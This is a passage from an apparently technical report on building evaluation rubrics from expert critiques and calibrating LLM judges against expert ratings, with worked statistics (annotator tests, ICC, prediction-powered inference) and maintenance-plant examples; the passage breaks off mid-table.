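The engineers in EngTrace marked calculations, which software can repeat and compare with a reference solution. A repair plan or a shift report has no reference solution, and the people who use such documents may never have written down what makes a good one. A team can show them drafts, collect their comments and turn the comments into a rubric. *Pairing Expert Critique with LLM-Driven Refinement* (Ling, Admassu and Rosenthal, 2026) describes how a team at Microsoft did this for financial briefs, which are written analyses of companies. The case is useful here because the team derived its criteria from thousands of comments, and no factory study seems to have done so on a similar scale.

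### Collecting the critiques

The method is called SME-C, for subject matter expert critique. It relies on experts being able to criticise a text much faster than they can write one. Ling and colleagues compiled 520 questions about companies, such as how a firm differs from its competitors, and had three chatbots answer each of them. A reviewer saw the three answers side by side, without the chatbots' names, and did four things:

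1. Voted for the best answer on content, on format and overall, or marked them "all about the same".
2. Wrote what they liked about their preferred answer.
3. Wrote what would make it even better.
4. Said whether the question applied to their own job, so that the team could take this into account when weighing their opinion.

The 411 reviewers worked in finance, strategy or corporate analysis and regularly read or wrote such briefs, but were not specialists in every topic. Most reviewed ten questions each, for $15. In 21 days they completed 3,853 reviews, which Ling and colleagues call critiques.

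Each review took less than five minutes, whereas Ling and colleagues estimate that an expert needs two to four hours to write a reference answer. The time saving is smaller than these figures suggest, because about seven people reviewed each question. Ten reviews took 20 to 30 minutes, so reviewing each question took roughly 15 to 22 minutes of expert time.

The reviewers probably didn't read everything. In the pilot round, the three answers to a question averaged about 1,480 words in total. Reading them in two or three minutes would require a speed of at least 490 words a minute, about twice the normal rate, and leave no time to vote or write. Ling and colleagues acknowledge that the side-by-side layout may draw attention to how answers look and discourage close reading.

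Reviewers also left 9.5% of the suggestions for improvement blank, and another 23% had five words or fewer. Some short comments, such as "add a table", are easy to act on, but "more detail" doesn't tell the team what to add. The paper mills' shortest notes had the same problem.

The votes were often divided. In the pilot, one answer got more than 60% of the votes on only 25 of 101 questions. Ten reviewers choosing at random among three answers would produce such a majority on about 6% of questions, so the reviewers did share some preferences. On the other 76 questions, a team that kept only the winning answer would discard at least 40% of the votes. Ling and colleagues think some of these questions had several legitimate answers.

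### From comments to criteria

Researchers first grouped the pilot comments by hand, marking recurring themes and counting them. This is slow, but it teaches designers and engineers what users expect, for example that emojis don't belong in a business document. For the rubric, the team relied on a faster version that uses a language model:

1. Software collects all the comments on one question, turns them into bullet points and replaces phrases like "Response B" with a neutral placeholder.
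2. A language model summarises what the reviewers praised and what they wanted changed.
3. The model compares these themes and the original comments with a baseline rubric that the product team already has.
4. It keeps each baseline criterion as it is or strengthens its wording with the reviewers' expectations. It adds a criterion only where the comments reveal something that the baseline doesn't cover.

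The table lists the five criteria this process produced beside the closest themes from the researchers' count of the pilot comments.

| Criterion | Closest themes, with share of reviews |
|---|---|
| Depth: covers the relevant factors | Praise for depth of information, 38% |
| Clarity and brevity | Praise for clarity and brevity, 30%; requests to shorten, 6% |
| Structure: logical grouping and clear headings | Requests for better headings, 20% |
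| Summaries and comparison tables | Requests for summaries or tables, 18%; praise for them, 16% |
| Citations | Requests for sources, 13% |

These criteria are much more general than the comments. An automated judge can check whether an answer cites sources, but to score depth it needs information about which factors are relevant to the question. Ling and colleagues found that the right length also varied by question, so a word limit would not capture what reviewers meant by brevity.

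None of the five criteria measures whether the figures are right. People who skim three answers will notice a missing heading more easily than a wrong profit margin, so counting the themes in their critiques gives the heading more weight. Ling and colleagues recommend their method for judging how useful and well communicated a text is, and advise separate checks where facts and numbers must be precise. A plant that used the method for repair instructions would need those checks from the start.

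The language model also produced criteria that the reviewers had not stated. It often listed comparisons with competitors as a mark of a good brief even when nobody had asked for them. Such a criterion may well be right, but it comes from the model, and a team could easily mistake it for the experts' view. Storing the supporting comments with each criterion would prevent this, because the team could send any criterion without comments to an expert for approval.

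The rule for updating the rubric also has no step for removing criteria. If the product team's baseline contains a criterion that experts consider pointless, it stays and affects every score. Reviewers are unlikely to complain about it because they see the answers but not the rubric.

### What the written comments added

Ling and colleagues tested the reviewers' comments by using them to improve the answers. A language model revised each answer from the main round in two ways. For one version, it received the comments and was told to keep what the reviewers had praised and make the changes they wanted. For the other, it was told only which answer had won the vote and had to work out the improvements itself. Ling and colleagues did not test whether an automated judge with this rubric would agree with the reviewers.

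Another 100 professionals then rated the winning answers and their two revisions from 1 to 10, without knowing which was which. The test covered the 50 questions on which the first reviewers had agreed most, so its results may not apply to more divisive ones.

| | Original | Revised from critiques | Revised from votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average rating | 6.87 | 7.33 | 7.29 |
| Questions on which this version scored highest | 18 | 22 | 10 |
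| Share of those preferring this version who wanted no further changes | 42% | 52% | 41% |

Both revisions were better than the original by more than chance is likely to explain. The 0.04-point difference between them could easily be chance, as could the differences in the last row. So on average, the written comments added almost nothing to what the model achieved with the votes.

The votes may not have added much either. When the model revised a winning answer, it was instructed to add domain knowledge and good practice and to preserve the answer's strengths. The vote mainly determined which answer the model worked on. To find out how much the experts contributed, Ling and colleagues would need a third revision in which the model improved an answer without any expert input.

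The average covers some large differences between questions. One question was about T-Mobile's average profit margin over five years. All nine of the first reviewers had preferred the same one of three answers, which set out the figures in a table, and they asked for changes such as putting the latest year first. The new reviewers gave that answer only 5.7, compared with 8.3 for the version revised using comments and 7.8 for the one revised using votes.

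The revisions based on votes were better when an answer needed cutting. In one case, the model cut a rambling answer from 1,643 words to 478, while the revision based on comments kept much of the irrelevant material. The model achieved the better result by ignoring an instruction, given for both kinds of revision, to stay within 20% of the original length.

Revision made some good answers worse. Originals rated 9 or 10 lost 2.2 points on average, while the weakest gained up to four. Part of this pattern is a statistical artefact. Each score averages about ten ratings, so an original with a very high score was probably rated a little too high by chance, and an equally good revision would tend to score lower. Still, a team has little reason to rewrite answers that experts already consider excellent.

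Written comments should help most when they contain something that the model could not have worked out. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, tested this by planting errors in good answers to 500 difficult questions, mostly about software and mathematics. They reversed a condition, for example, or deleted a crucial detail. Two language models then tried to improve the answers with different amounts of feedback:

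| Feedback | Errors fixed by Gemini 3 Flash | Errors fixed by the smaller Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.3% | 49.2% |
| "Something is wrong" | 89.7% | 59.5% |
| What is wrong | 92.8% | 65.9% |
| How to fix it | 95.6% | 80.8% |

More specific feedback helped both models, the weaker one far more. Feedback from real conversations also raised the success rate, from 70% to 89% for Gemini. That result is less certain because an automated judge assessed whether each problem had been fixed, and its assessments of real conversations agreed poorly with a human annotator's (kappa 0.24, compared with 0.81 for the planted errors).

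Don-Yehiya and colleagues also found that automated judges can miss the benefit of feedback. In cases where Gemini had needed feedback to fix the planted error, a stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, preferred the corrected answer to the uncorrected one only 54.6% of the time. Problems that a model can't find when improving an answer also tend to be hard for a similar model to notice when judging one. A team that asks an automated judge whether its experts' comments are worth collecting could therefore get the wrong answer, a problem Ling and colleagues avoided by asking people.

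Comments and votes may have done equally well for the financial briefs because the reviewers mostly asked for headings, tables and sources, which a language model can predict that a brief needs. Comments from maintenance technicians might add more than the finance professionals' comments did, because they could include facts a model can't infer, such as that a particular pump was installed backwards in 2019. This would need its own test.

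### Criteria that change during grading

In SME-C, experts comment on outputs before the criteria are written. But many teams ask experts for a rubric before showing them any outputs. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, found a problem with writing the rubric first. They watched nine software practitioners grade a language model's attempts to list the people, companies and other entities mentioned in tweets. The participants needed criteria to grade the lists, but grading also changed their criteria, which Shankar and colleagues call *criteria drift*.

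Five participants wanted to add criteria when they saw a kind of mistake they had not expected. The same five also reinterpreted their existing criteria. Two of them first required every entity in a list to be a proper noun, but after seeing more lists, they wanted to require only that most entities were. One participant knowingly gave bad grades to acceptable outputs to stay consistent with earlier grades.

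Shankar and colleagues doubt that more time would settle the criteria, because people adapt them to the outputs they see, and a new model produces new kinds of output. Their study was small and the sessions were short, so it can't show how long drift continues. One of the eight practitioners whom Pan, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024) interviewed for *Human-Centered Design Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* also struggled to define criteria before seeing any outputs. The 12 practitioners in *Who's Keeping Score?* (Chopra, Shankar and colleagues, 2026) likewise discovered their criteria as they worked through examples.

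Later tools are designed to accommodate drift. Chopra and colleagues built one in which a language model first compares texts, then proposes scores and criteria that would explain them. When the user corrects a score or edits a criterion, the software rescores everything. Experts who tried it quickly came to trust the proposed criteria, which is convenient, but risky if the criteria are wrong. *iRULER* (Bai, Muller and colleagues, 2026) applies a second rubric to the user's own and suggests ways to make vague criteria more specific.

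Drift is easy to confuse with ordinary inconsistency. Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, had 63 researchers rate AI-generated research ideas in two rounds, typically about three weeks apart. One human-written idea appeared in both rounds. The researchers' two ratings of it agreed only moderately, with an intraclass correlation of 0.59. The importance they gave to qualities such as originality and clarity did not change significantly, so they seem to have applied much the same criteria inconsistently.

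Zhang and colleagues also fitted an automated evaluator to the first round of ratings and used it to choose the ideas for the second. The new ideas scored 0.29 points higher on a ten-point scale, but the score of an unchanged idea repeated in both rounds rose by 0.44 points. After correction for this rise, the improvement disappeared. The rise could itself be chance, so the study doesn't prove that the evaluator was useless, but it shows how a team without a repeated item could mistake more generous reviewers for a better system.

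Drift also distorts the comparison between experts and automated judges. In a hypothetical example, an engineer grades 100 repair instructions and decides after the first 40 that every instruction must name the tool required. Ten of those 40 had already passed without naming it. An automated judge that applies the final rubric perfectly would disagree with the engineer on those ten, and the team might try to change the judge even though it is right. The engineer should regrade the first 40 under the final rubric. In later rounds, the team should record which version of the rubric each grade used and include a few old items to check whether standards have changed.

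### How one team involved its experts

Published methods tend to describe the plan for involving experts but not what happens when time runs short. *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* (Szymanski, Anuyah and colleagues, 2026) gives a fuller account. One of the researchers spent 12 weeks on a university team building a chatbot to advise lecturers on teaching, with the university's teaching consultants as the experts.

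The three developers first drafted evaluation criteria from advice they found online. They thought these criteria were too generic, so they held three 90-minute workshops, each with two experts. The experts read the draft criteria, saw how an automated judge had applied them to the chatbot's answers, and suggested changes. These changes clarified wording and scales but did not restructure the criteria. Several experts lost track of whether they were supposed to assess the chatbot or the judge's rubric. One asked to change a criterion and immediately see how the scores changed, which the workshop did not allow.

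The team then asked the experts to rate the chatbot's answers using the new criteria. For each answer, an expert had to read a whole conversation, decide which criteria applied, and give a rating and a reason. This was so tedious that the developers took over the rating, as they felt they had learned in the workshops how the experts would judge. They also adjusted the automated judge's instructions until its rankings came closer to a mixture of the experts' assessments and their own.

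By that stage, the judge's agreement with the developers no longer showed that it agreed with experts. If the developers had misunderstood a criterion, they could have trained the same misunderstanding into the judge and then taken its agreement as confirmation. The team could have checked for this with little effort by having an expert and a developer separately rate the same 20 answers.

The developers also treated a criterion as less important if most answers got perfect scores on it, because it didn't help them compare models. That makes sense for choosing between two models. However, all current models might pass a criterion such as "tells the technician to isolate the power", and a plant would still need to know at once if the next one didn't.

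The experts trusted the university and said they would be less comfortable helping a commercial company. One worried about giving the system "all my tips and tricks". Writing example conversations for the chatbot to learn from was so repetitive that one expert could manage only two or three at a time. Szymanski and colleagues recommend telling experts in advance whether their contributions will be used for evaluation, training or both. This was a single team at one university, but a technician whose employer wants to automate part of the job may well have similar worries.

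### From a technician's comment to a test

In a constructed example, a maintenance assistant advises a technician to top up the oil in a gearbox because the sight glass, a small window in the housing, shows a low level. An experienced technician comments:

"Not while it's running. The glass always reads low then, so you overfill it and it overheats. Stop it and give it ten minutes. And if it's low again next month, find the leak."

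In a count like the one for the financial briefs, this would be one comment among hundreds and would rank far below requests for clearer headings. A plant therefore needs a separate rule that any comment about damage or injury goes to an engineer, however few people made it.

The engineer first splits the comment into its claims and checks how widely each one applies. Gears in this kind of gearbox throw the oil around, so the level in the window drops while the machine runs. Other gearboxes have a pump and a separate tank, and their manuals may say to check the level during operation. The waiting time also differs between models. The engineer writes this criterion:

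*If the answer tells the technician to check the oil in a splash-lubricated gearbox, does it first say to stop the gearbox and wait for the time given in the manual?*

If the plant's baseline rubric already includes "steps are in a safe order", this question would strengthen that criterion with a specific case. Otherwise, it would be a new criterion.

Other teams have automated parts of this work. *From Feedback to Checklists* (2025) describes a similar process for comments on AI-written clinical notes, and *AutoChecklist* (2026) offers software that turns feedback into general yes-or-no questions, removes duplicates and checks that a language model can apply each one. A longer checklist is not always an improvement, though. *Are Checklists Really Useful for Automatic Evaluation of Generative Tasks?* (2025) reports that checklists improve automated evaluation in some cases and not in others.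 The engineer should therefore try the question on a few answers with known verdicts before adding it to the rubric:

| Assistant's answer | Correct verdict for this gearbox |
|---|---|
| Stop the gearbox, wait ten minutes as the manual says, then read the glass | Pass |
| Read the glass with the gearbox running, then stop it to add oil | Fail |
| Wait ten minutes, then read the glass | Fail, because the gearbox may still be running |
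| Tighten the drive belt | Not applicable |

The engineer should also reverse the criterion, so that an answer passes if it says to read the glass while the gearbox is running. The first two verdicts should then swap. Automated judges often fail this kind of test. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reversed the criteria for 1,000 medical conversations while leaving the answers unchanged. Gemma's verdict changed as it should in only 16.8% of cases, and LLaMA's in 32.2%. A small language model had written the reversed criteria, and some may have been faulty despite a manual check. Even so, a judge that gives the same verdict under opposite criteria is probably scoring its general impression of the answer.

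A criterion that passes these tests still contains less than the comment did:

| In the comment | What the criterion loses | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The glass reads low while the gearbox runs | The reason, so a judge may fail a safe alternative such as checking before the morning start-up | Add the reason and accepted alternatives to the rubric |
| Overfilling makes the gearbox overheat | The seriousness, since one failed question may cost no more than a missing heading | Make it an automatic fail |
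| Ten minutes | The technician's own experience, which may differ from the manual for a good reason | Ask the technician, and correct the plant's instructions if necessary |
| Low again next month means a leak | The whole point, because the criterion covers only one oil check | Write a second criterion about repeated top-ups |

Some teams avoid part of this loss by giving the comments directly to an automated judge as examples. Keeping the original comment with the criterion also helps, because the next engineer to revise the rubric can see what the technician meant. Neither would be enough for the leak, because both the judge and the assistant would need the gearbox's work orders from the past few months to recognise a repeated top-up.

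## How Databricks and Amazon fitted automated judges to expert ratings

A scoring criterion rarely captures everything in the expert comment it is based on. Databricks, which sells data and AI software, therefore gives its automated judges both general rules drawn from experts' comments and the commented examples themselves. Researchers at Amazon planned to revise their judge's rubric until its scores agreed with experts' scores. Both companies have published figures on how closely their judges matched the experts. Databricks' judges scored data-science code and Amazon's scored workplace training, so a maintenance team in an industrial plant could copy the methods but shouldn't expect the same error rates.

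### Nine judges for data-science notebooks

Databricks sells Genie Code, an AI agent that writes and runs data-science code, and has charged for it by usage since July 2026, according to the product's documentation, *Genie Code*. The evidence about the judges that evaluate it also comes from Databricks. Nosov, Martinović and colleagues describe in *Using MemAlign to Improve Evaluation of Traditional Machine Learning in Genie Code* how they built the judges and corrected them with MemAlign, which Databricks also develops.

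If a user asks Genie Code to predict which flights will run late tomorrow, it produces a notebook, a document that combines code with its results. Nine automated judges each score one aspect of the notebook, such as how it trains the model, fills in missing data or explains its steps. A 3 means good, a 2 means acceptable with gaps, and a 1 means a fundamental problem. Human experts graded 50 notebooks using the same rubrics and gave a short reason for each score.

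Nosov and colleagues measured the *mean absolute error*, the average distance between the judge's score and the expert's. On four of the nine aspects, the error was 0.10 points or less. On four others it ranged from 0.41 to 0.68, which is a lot when the largest possible error is 2. The judges were too lenient, and they often missed technical faults such as training code that ran but made no logical sense.

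### How MemAlign works

Databricks' *MemAlign* gives an example of what a general-purpose judge misses. A user asks for revenue by customer segment, and an assistant writes a database query. The judge approves it because the query is valid and efficient. The expert rejects it because it counts cancelled orders, ignores currency differences and reads raw tables instead of the company's certified ones. MemAlign is designed to pass this kind of knowledge to the judge:

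1. Experts score a batch of outputs and explain their scores in writing.
2. A language model distils the explanations into general rules, such as "use certified tables, not raw ones". Databricks calls this collection *semantic memory*.
3. The software also stores individual examples with the experts' corrections, especially cases the judge got wrong. This is *episodic memory*.
4. When a new output arrives, the judge receives the original rubric, all the rules and the stored examples most similar to that output. MLflow's *MemAlign Optimizer (Experimental)*, the documentation for the software, gives a default of five examples.
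5. If experts change their minds, the team deletes or overwrites the outdated feedback, and the software updates the memory.

The rules are ordinary sentences, so an expert can read them and strike out any that are wrong.

### Prompt search and fine-tuning

A team can also fit a judge by automated prompt search. A language model analyzes the judge's mistakes and rewrites the judge's instructions, and software keeps the versions that agree best with the experts. MLflow's *GEPA Alignment Optimizer* describes one such search, which by default makes up to four evaluation calls per training example, or up to 200 for 50 examples. Fine-tuning instead changes the judge model's weights by training it on expert-scored examples.

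Databricks compared MemAlign with three prompt searches, using up to 50 examples from each of ten datasets. It did not run fine-tuning, so the table's figure of about 1,000 carefully written examples is an estimate from the Amazon study, *Transforming Expert Insight into Scalable AI Assessment*, by Choma, Sankaranarayanan and Cherukuri. Databricks' *Align LLM judges with human feedback* recommends starting with at least ten examples, but says that 50 to 100 work better and that at least 30% should be poor outputs.

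| Method | What changes | Expert examples | Computing cost and time |
|---|---|---|---|
| MemAlign | Rules and examples given to the judge | At least 10, preferably 50–100 | $0.03 and about 40 seconds |
| Prompt search | Wording of the judge's instructions | Up to 50 in this comparison | $1–5 and 9–85 minutes |
| Fine-tuning | The model's weights | About 1,000 | No comparable figure |

The difference in money hardly matters, because if an engineer takes ten minutes to review an output, 50 reviews take more than eight hours, whichever method the team uses afterwards. The speed is more useful, because an expert can correct the judge and see the effect at once, as one of the teaching consultants in the university chatbot project had wanted to do. However, MemAlign adds roughly a second to every output the judge scores later, because it has to search its memory.

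On unseen examples, MemAlign was better than the prompt searches at judging whether answers were correct, and about as good on the other kinds of judgement. On examples it had already seen, its accuracy often exceeded 90%, while the searches tended to level off in the 70s and 80s. That higher accuracy is less impressive because MemAlign's memory may contain the expert's verdicts on those examples.

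Databricks also compared written comments with scores alone. Comments worked slightly better with five examples or fewer, and the gap narrowed as examples were added. An expert with half an hour should therefore explain a few ratings. A plant that already has hundreds of scored reports may not need to ask experts for the reasons behind them.

A team can use other metrics alongside automated judges. *AutoMetrics* (Ryan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) combines criteria generated from a small amount of human feedback with metrics retrieved from a collection of 48.

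### The error before and after

Nosov and colleagues tested their corrected judges on separate examples. They divided the 50 notebooks into four groups, fitted each judge to three groups and tested it on the fourth, then repeated this until every group had served as the test. They also ran the experiment with the general rules but without the stored examples:

| Aspect | Error before | Error with rules and examples | Effect of rules alone |
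|---|---|---|---|
| Training the model | 0.680 | 0.180 | Error fell by 0.420 |
| Using the model | 0.562 | 0.125 | Error fell by 0.294, possibly by chance |
| Filling in missing data | 0.474 | 0.053 | No change |
| Exploring the data | 0.407 | 0.537, possibly by chance | Error may have fallen |
| Logging experiments | 0.062 | Slightly higher, possibly by chance | Error rose to 0.396 |

Almost every judge did worse without the stored examples. The researchers had feared that 50 notebooks would be too few to contain a close match for a new one, so that the retrieved examples would confuse the judge. A rule such as "handle missing values appropriately" probably needs examples to show what the experts consider appropriate.

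Some of these results are based on few notebooks, because an aspect such as missing data doesn't apply to every task. The two errors for missing data, 0.474 and 0.053, equal 9/19 and 1/19, so the experts probably graded this aspect on 19 notebooks, or on 38. If there were 19, the 89% reduction that Databricks advertises means the total error fell from nine points to one.

The published confidence intervals are also too narrow. To compute them, Nosov and colleagues repeatedly drew 100 notebooks at random from their 50, allowing repeats. The standard method, bootstrapping, would draw 50 each time, the size of the original sample. Drawing twice as many makes the intervals about 30% narrower than they should be. The three large improvements would probably still be distinguishable from chance after correction.

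It is harder to tell how much the judges learned about data science. If experts gave 45 of 50 notebooks a 2 for some aspect and the other five a 1 or a 3, a judge that always answered 2 would have an error of only 0.10. Nosov and colleagues don't report how often the experts gave each score, or how well a simple correction for leniency would have worked. A plant should include both in its own test, along with the share of bad outputs that the judge caught. If the plant only needs a correct average score, it can adjust the average statistically without changing the judge.

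### Changes to the product

Nosov and colleagues say that the improved judges helped them find and fix gaps in Genie Code's guidance on machine learning, but they don't list the gaps or measure whether the notebooks got better. In *coSTAR*, Polyzotis gives a specific example from another Databricks agent, which analyses data. A judge detected that the agent's code for creating database views (saved queries) departed from the company's official recommendations. The agent's instructions didn't specify whether to create temporary or permanent views. A coding assistant added the missing guidance, and the agent then passed the test without failing any others. Because the standard came from official documentation, the example doesn't show what the experts' ratings contributed.

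At Databricks, a coding assistant now revises agents until the judges pass them, and an engineer reviews the changes. Polyzotis reports that this cut the time to check a change from two weeks to hours. An agent revised this way may do well on the test tasks but fail on new ones, so the company adds failures from real use to its tests. It also has to recalibrate the judges with new expert grades as the agents change.

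### Amazon's loop

In 2025, Choma and colleagues described a similar process for an AI system that writes training courses for Amazon's employees. It has four phases:

1. *Elicitation.* The team interviews experts, analyses their past feedback and decides which qualities matter most. One is whether a workplace scenario feels realistic.
2. *Rubric drafting.* For each quality, a language model writes a definition, a scoring rubric, examples of different scores and a standard for checking the criterion.
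3. *Scoring.* An automated judge, Claude Sonnet 4, applies the rubric. The team averages several runs to reduce random variation.
4. *Recalibration.* Experts score the same material without seeing the judge's scores. The team looks for patterns in the disagreements, revises the rubric or the judge's instructions, and measures again until agreement is high enough.

The threshold for "high enough" depends on how well the experts agree with each other. Amazon's experts score without seeing the judge's scores. In the workflow Databricks recommends to its customers, experts correct scores the judge has already given, which risks the same automation bias as the heatmaps at Los Alamos.

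For the first test, experts gave 60 ratings to 13 pieces of course material, and the judge scored the same material. Choma and colleagues report a Pearson correlation of 0.31 between expert and judge, and an intraclass correlation (ICC) that reached 0.94 in "one variant". The judge again gave slightly higher scores than the experts did. Choma and colleagues expected further rounds to improve agreement but report no results after recalibration, so the study does not show that the loop works.

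### Why 0.94 and 0.31 cannot describe the same scores

A Pearson correlation measures how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line. If r is the correlation and s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations of the experts' and the judge's scores, the usual ICC for single scores, ignoring any constant offset, is:

ICC = 2 × r × s₁ × s₂ / (s₁² + s₂²)

Because s₁² + s₂² is always at least 2 × s₁ × s₂, this ICC is at most equal to the correlation when the correlation is positive. With a correlation of 0.31, the ICC for the same pairs of scores is at most 0.31. Versions of the ICC that also penalise a constant offset are generally even lower.

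An ICC for averaged scores can be higher, but the Spearman–Brown formula gives only 0.47 for the average of one expert's score and the judge's. Reaching 0.94 would take an average of about 34 such ratings, and Amazon had fewer than five expert ratings per item. Even if the team averaged those first, their average's correlation with the judge's scores would rise to roughly 0.66 at most (0.31 × √4.6), unless the experts tended to contradict one another.

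Averaging over whole criteria could produce a much higher figure. In a constructed example, an expert and a judge score four courses on three criteria:

| Criterion | Expert's scores | Judge's scores | Average, expert and judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clarity | 1, 3, 1, 3 | 1, 1, 3, 3 | 2 and 2 |
| Realism | 2, 4, 2, 4 | 2, 2, 4, 4 | 3 and 3 |
| Structure | 3, 5, 3, 5 | 3, 3, 5, 5 | 4 and 4 |

Across the 12 pairs of scores, the correlation and the ICC for single scores are both 0.4. The averages match exactly, so their ICC is 1. The company could use this judge to learn that its courses are weakest on clarity, but not to find the unclear courses, because on each criterion the judge's scores have no relation to the expert's.

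Amazon's 0.94 may have come from averages like these, from a few favourable criteria, from comparing experts with each other, or from comparing repeated runs of the judge. Choma and colleagues don't say which. To interpret the figure, a reader would need to know what the rows and columns of the ICC table were, whether the figure applies to single or averaged scores, and how many scores went into each average. The list of 60 pairs would be the most useful thing to request, because anyone could recalculate both numbers from it.

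The correlation's p-value of 0.016 is consistent with a calculation that treats 60 pairs as independent, but several ratings of the same course are not independent, so the evidence is weaker than it looks. The mean absolute error was 0.40 on a "normalised" scale. If that scale runs from 0 to 1, the judge and the experts were further apart on average than two numbers picked at random from that range, which differ by an average of 0.33.

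### The alternative annotator test

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose a yes-or-no test for whether a judge is good enough to replace an expert, which a company can't determine from any of these statistics. The judge passes if it matches a panel of experts about as well as one of the panel's own members does.

The test needs at least three experts and usually 50 to 100 examples that all of them have scored. An evaluator leaves out each expert in turn and checks, for each example, whether the judge or that expert agrees more closely with the rest of the panel. A tie counts in favour of both.

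In a constructed example, engineers A, B and C each pass or fail the same 100 repair plans. They agree on 70 plans, and the judge contradicts all three on 16 of those. On the other 30, one engineer disagrees with the other two:

| Left-out engineer | Judge closer | Engineer closer | Tied | Judge at least as close | Engineer at least as close |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 16 | 80 | 84% | 96% |
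| B | 7 | 16 | 77 | 84% | 93% |
| C | 11 | 16 | 73 | 84% | 89% |

The judge does worse than every engineer, but it can still pass. Calderon and colleagues allow it a margin because a judge is cheaper than a person, and they suggest 20 percentage points when the people are experts. The judge "wins" against an engineer if a statistical test shows that it trails by less than the margin. It trails A, B and C by 12, 9 and 5 points. After a correction for making three comparisons, it wins against B and C, but the result for A could still be due to chance. The judge passes because it wins against at least half of the panel.

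Passing therefore means that the judge is not much worse than an expert, given what it saves. With no margin, this judge would not win against any of the engineers. Calderon and colleagues suggest stricter thresholds where mistakes are serious. The 16 plans on which the judge contradicted all three engineers deserve a closer look before a plant relies on it.

The test should also cover each criterion separately. When Calderon and colleagues tried it on photographs of skin lesions, the models passed on features of colour but did poorly on features of shape, such as irregular borders. In a dataset of summaries, experts had given the top score for factual consistency 89% of the time. The only model to pass on that criterion also gave the top score most of the time, though its scores across the dataset's four criteria barely correlated with the experts'. A plant where nearly every report is acceptable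 would face the same problem. Calderon and colleagues suggest giving rare scores more weight.

Large panels often divide the work so that nobody scores everything. *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026) describes a study in which 288 raters each judged only ten pairs of texts, too few for the test to compare the judge with each person. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) adapts the test for such panels. The adapted version repeatedly draws three human scores for each example, replaces one with the judge's, and measures how much Krippendorff's alpha changes. By default, disagreement (1 minus alpha) may grow by no more than a tenth. If three experts have an alpha of 0.70, their disagreement is 0.30, so the test must show that alpha stays above 0.67 when the judge replaces one of them.

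Omar and colleagues tested 18 models on 20 datasets. The models passed in 35% of the combinations of model and dataset with one standard style of prompt, and in 47% with the best prompt for each combination. The second figure is somewhat inflated, because the best prompts were chosen on the test data, where some prompts can score well by chance. Omar and colleagues also advise using the test only if human agreement is at least 0.2. In their simulations, a judge that answered at random could pass when agreement was below 0.1.

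Neither test can detect mistakes that the whole panel shares, like the 12 DiagnosticIQ questions that all nine practitioners got wrong.

### When the fitted judge goes wrong

If one expert supplies all the comments, the judge may copy that person's habits. If an engineer always fails repair plans that don't include a photograph, for instance, MemAlign would turn this into a rule. The judge's error would decrease on new plans too, as long as the same engineer graded them, so testing on separate examples wouldn't reveal the problem. The plant also needs to test the judge against an engineer whose comments weren't used to fit it, for example by fitting it to the comments of two engineers and testing it against a third.

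The judge can't learn a consistent rule from contradictory comments. Databricks' experts disagreed most about exploring the data, and the judge didn't improve on that aspect. Its error rose from 0.41 to 0.54, though the rise could be due to chance. Nosov and colleagues attribute this to the disputed examples, since leaving them out may have helped. It would be better to settle such disputes before storing the comments, as the EngTrace engineers did with their disputed steps. Two experts who disagree may both be right under different conditions, so the rule has to state the condition. For example, "replace the bearing now" suits a machine with no backup, while "keep watching it" suits one with a spare.

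A rule can also become outdated when the process changes. A plant might switch to a grease that lets a bearing run safely at 85°C, while the judge still fails any answer that accepts more than 80°C. Databricks' *Memory scaling for AI agents* reports a related problem, in which agents doing data work retrieved wrong results from their own earlier notebooks and reused them with more confidence. A judge that retrieves an outdated verdict could make the same kind of mistake whenever a similar case comes up.

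MLflow provides a command that removes what the judge learned from particular examples, but somebody has to know which ones to select. The plant should therefore store each comment with its date, its author, the machine and the version of the procedure in force. When the grease changes, an engineer can use these records to find every verdict that depended on the old limit. The engineer also has to regrade the affected examples in the held-out set, as after any change to a rubric.

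## Combining a small expert sample with many automated scores

Fitting a judge to expert ratings reduces its errors but rarely removes them all, so its pass rate will still be somewhat wrong. A team can correct the pass rate without changing the judge if experts review a small random sample of the answers the judge scored.

In a constructed example, a maintenance assistant answers 4,000 questions, and an automated judge passes 91% of the answers. Experts review 200 of the answers, picked at random, and pass 82% of them, while the judge passes 90% of the same 200, as the table in the opening section shows. The team wants to know what share of all 4,000 the experts would pass. The judge's 91% covers every answer but is too high. The experts' 82% is unbiased but comes from only 200 answers, so it may be off by several points by chance.

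### Correcting the judge's average

*Prediction-powered inference* (PPI) uses both figures. Anastasios Angelopoulos and others introduced it in 2023 as a general way to combine a few careful measurements with many machine predictions. It starts from a simple identity:

experts' pass rate on all answers = judge's pass rate on all answers + average of (expert − judge) on all answers

The team knows the first term on the right. It doesn't know the second, but it can estimate it from the 200 reviewed answers, because they are a random sample. If A is the judge's score and E the expert's, each 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, then:

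estimate = A(all) + [E(reviewed) − A(reviewed)] = 0.91 + (0.82 − 0.90) = 0.83

The margin of error depends on how much the differences vary. The expert's score minus the judge's is −1 for the 20 answers that only the judge passed, +1 for the four that only the expert passed, and 0 for the other 176. The variance of these differences is 24/200 − 0.08² = 0.1136, and the variance of the judge's scores is 0.91 × 0.09 = 0.0819. The 95% margin is therefore:

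1.96 × √(0.0819 / 4,000 + 0.1136 / 200) ≈ 0.048

The estimate is 83%, plus or minus 4.8 points. The reviewed answers are among the 4,000, so the two terms aren't quite independent, but allowing for this changes the margin by less than 0.1 points. The experts' verdicts alone give 82%, with a margin of 1.96 × √(0.82 × 0.18 / 200), or 5.3 points. Without the judge, the experts would have to review about 250 answers to reach a margin of 4.8 points, so the judge's 4,000 scores are worth about 50 extra reviews.

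### How the gain depends on the judge

The 4,000 automated scores are only as useful as fifty expert reviews, because this judge misses more than half of the bad answers. The next table shows the margin for better and worse judges, with the experts still reviewing 200 answers and passing 82% of them.

| Disagreements in 200 answers | Judge too lenient / too strict | PPI margin | Expert reviews needed for the same margin |
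|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 30 / 10 | 6.1 points | about 150 |
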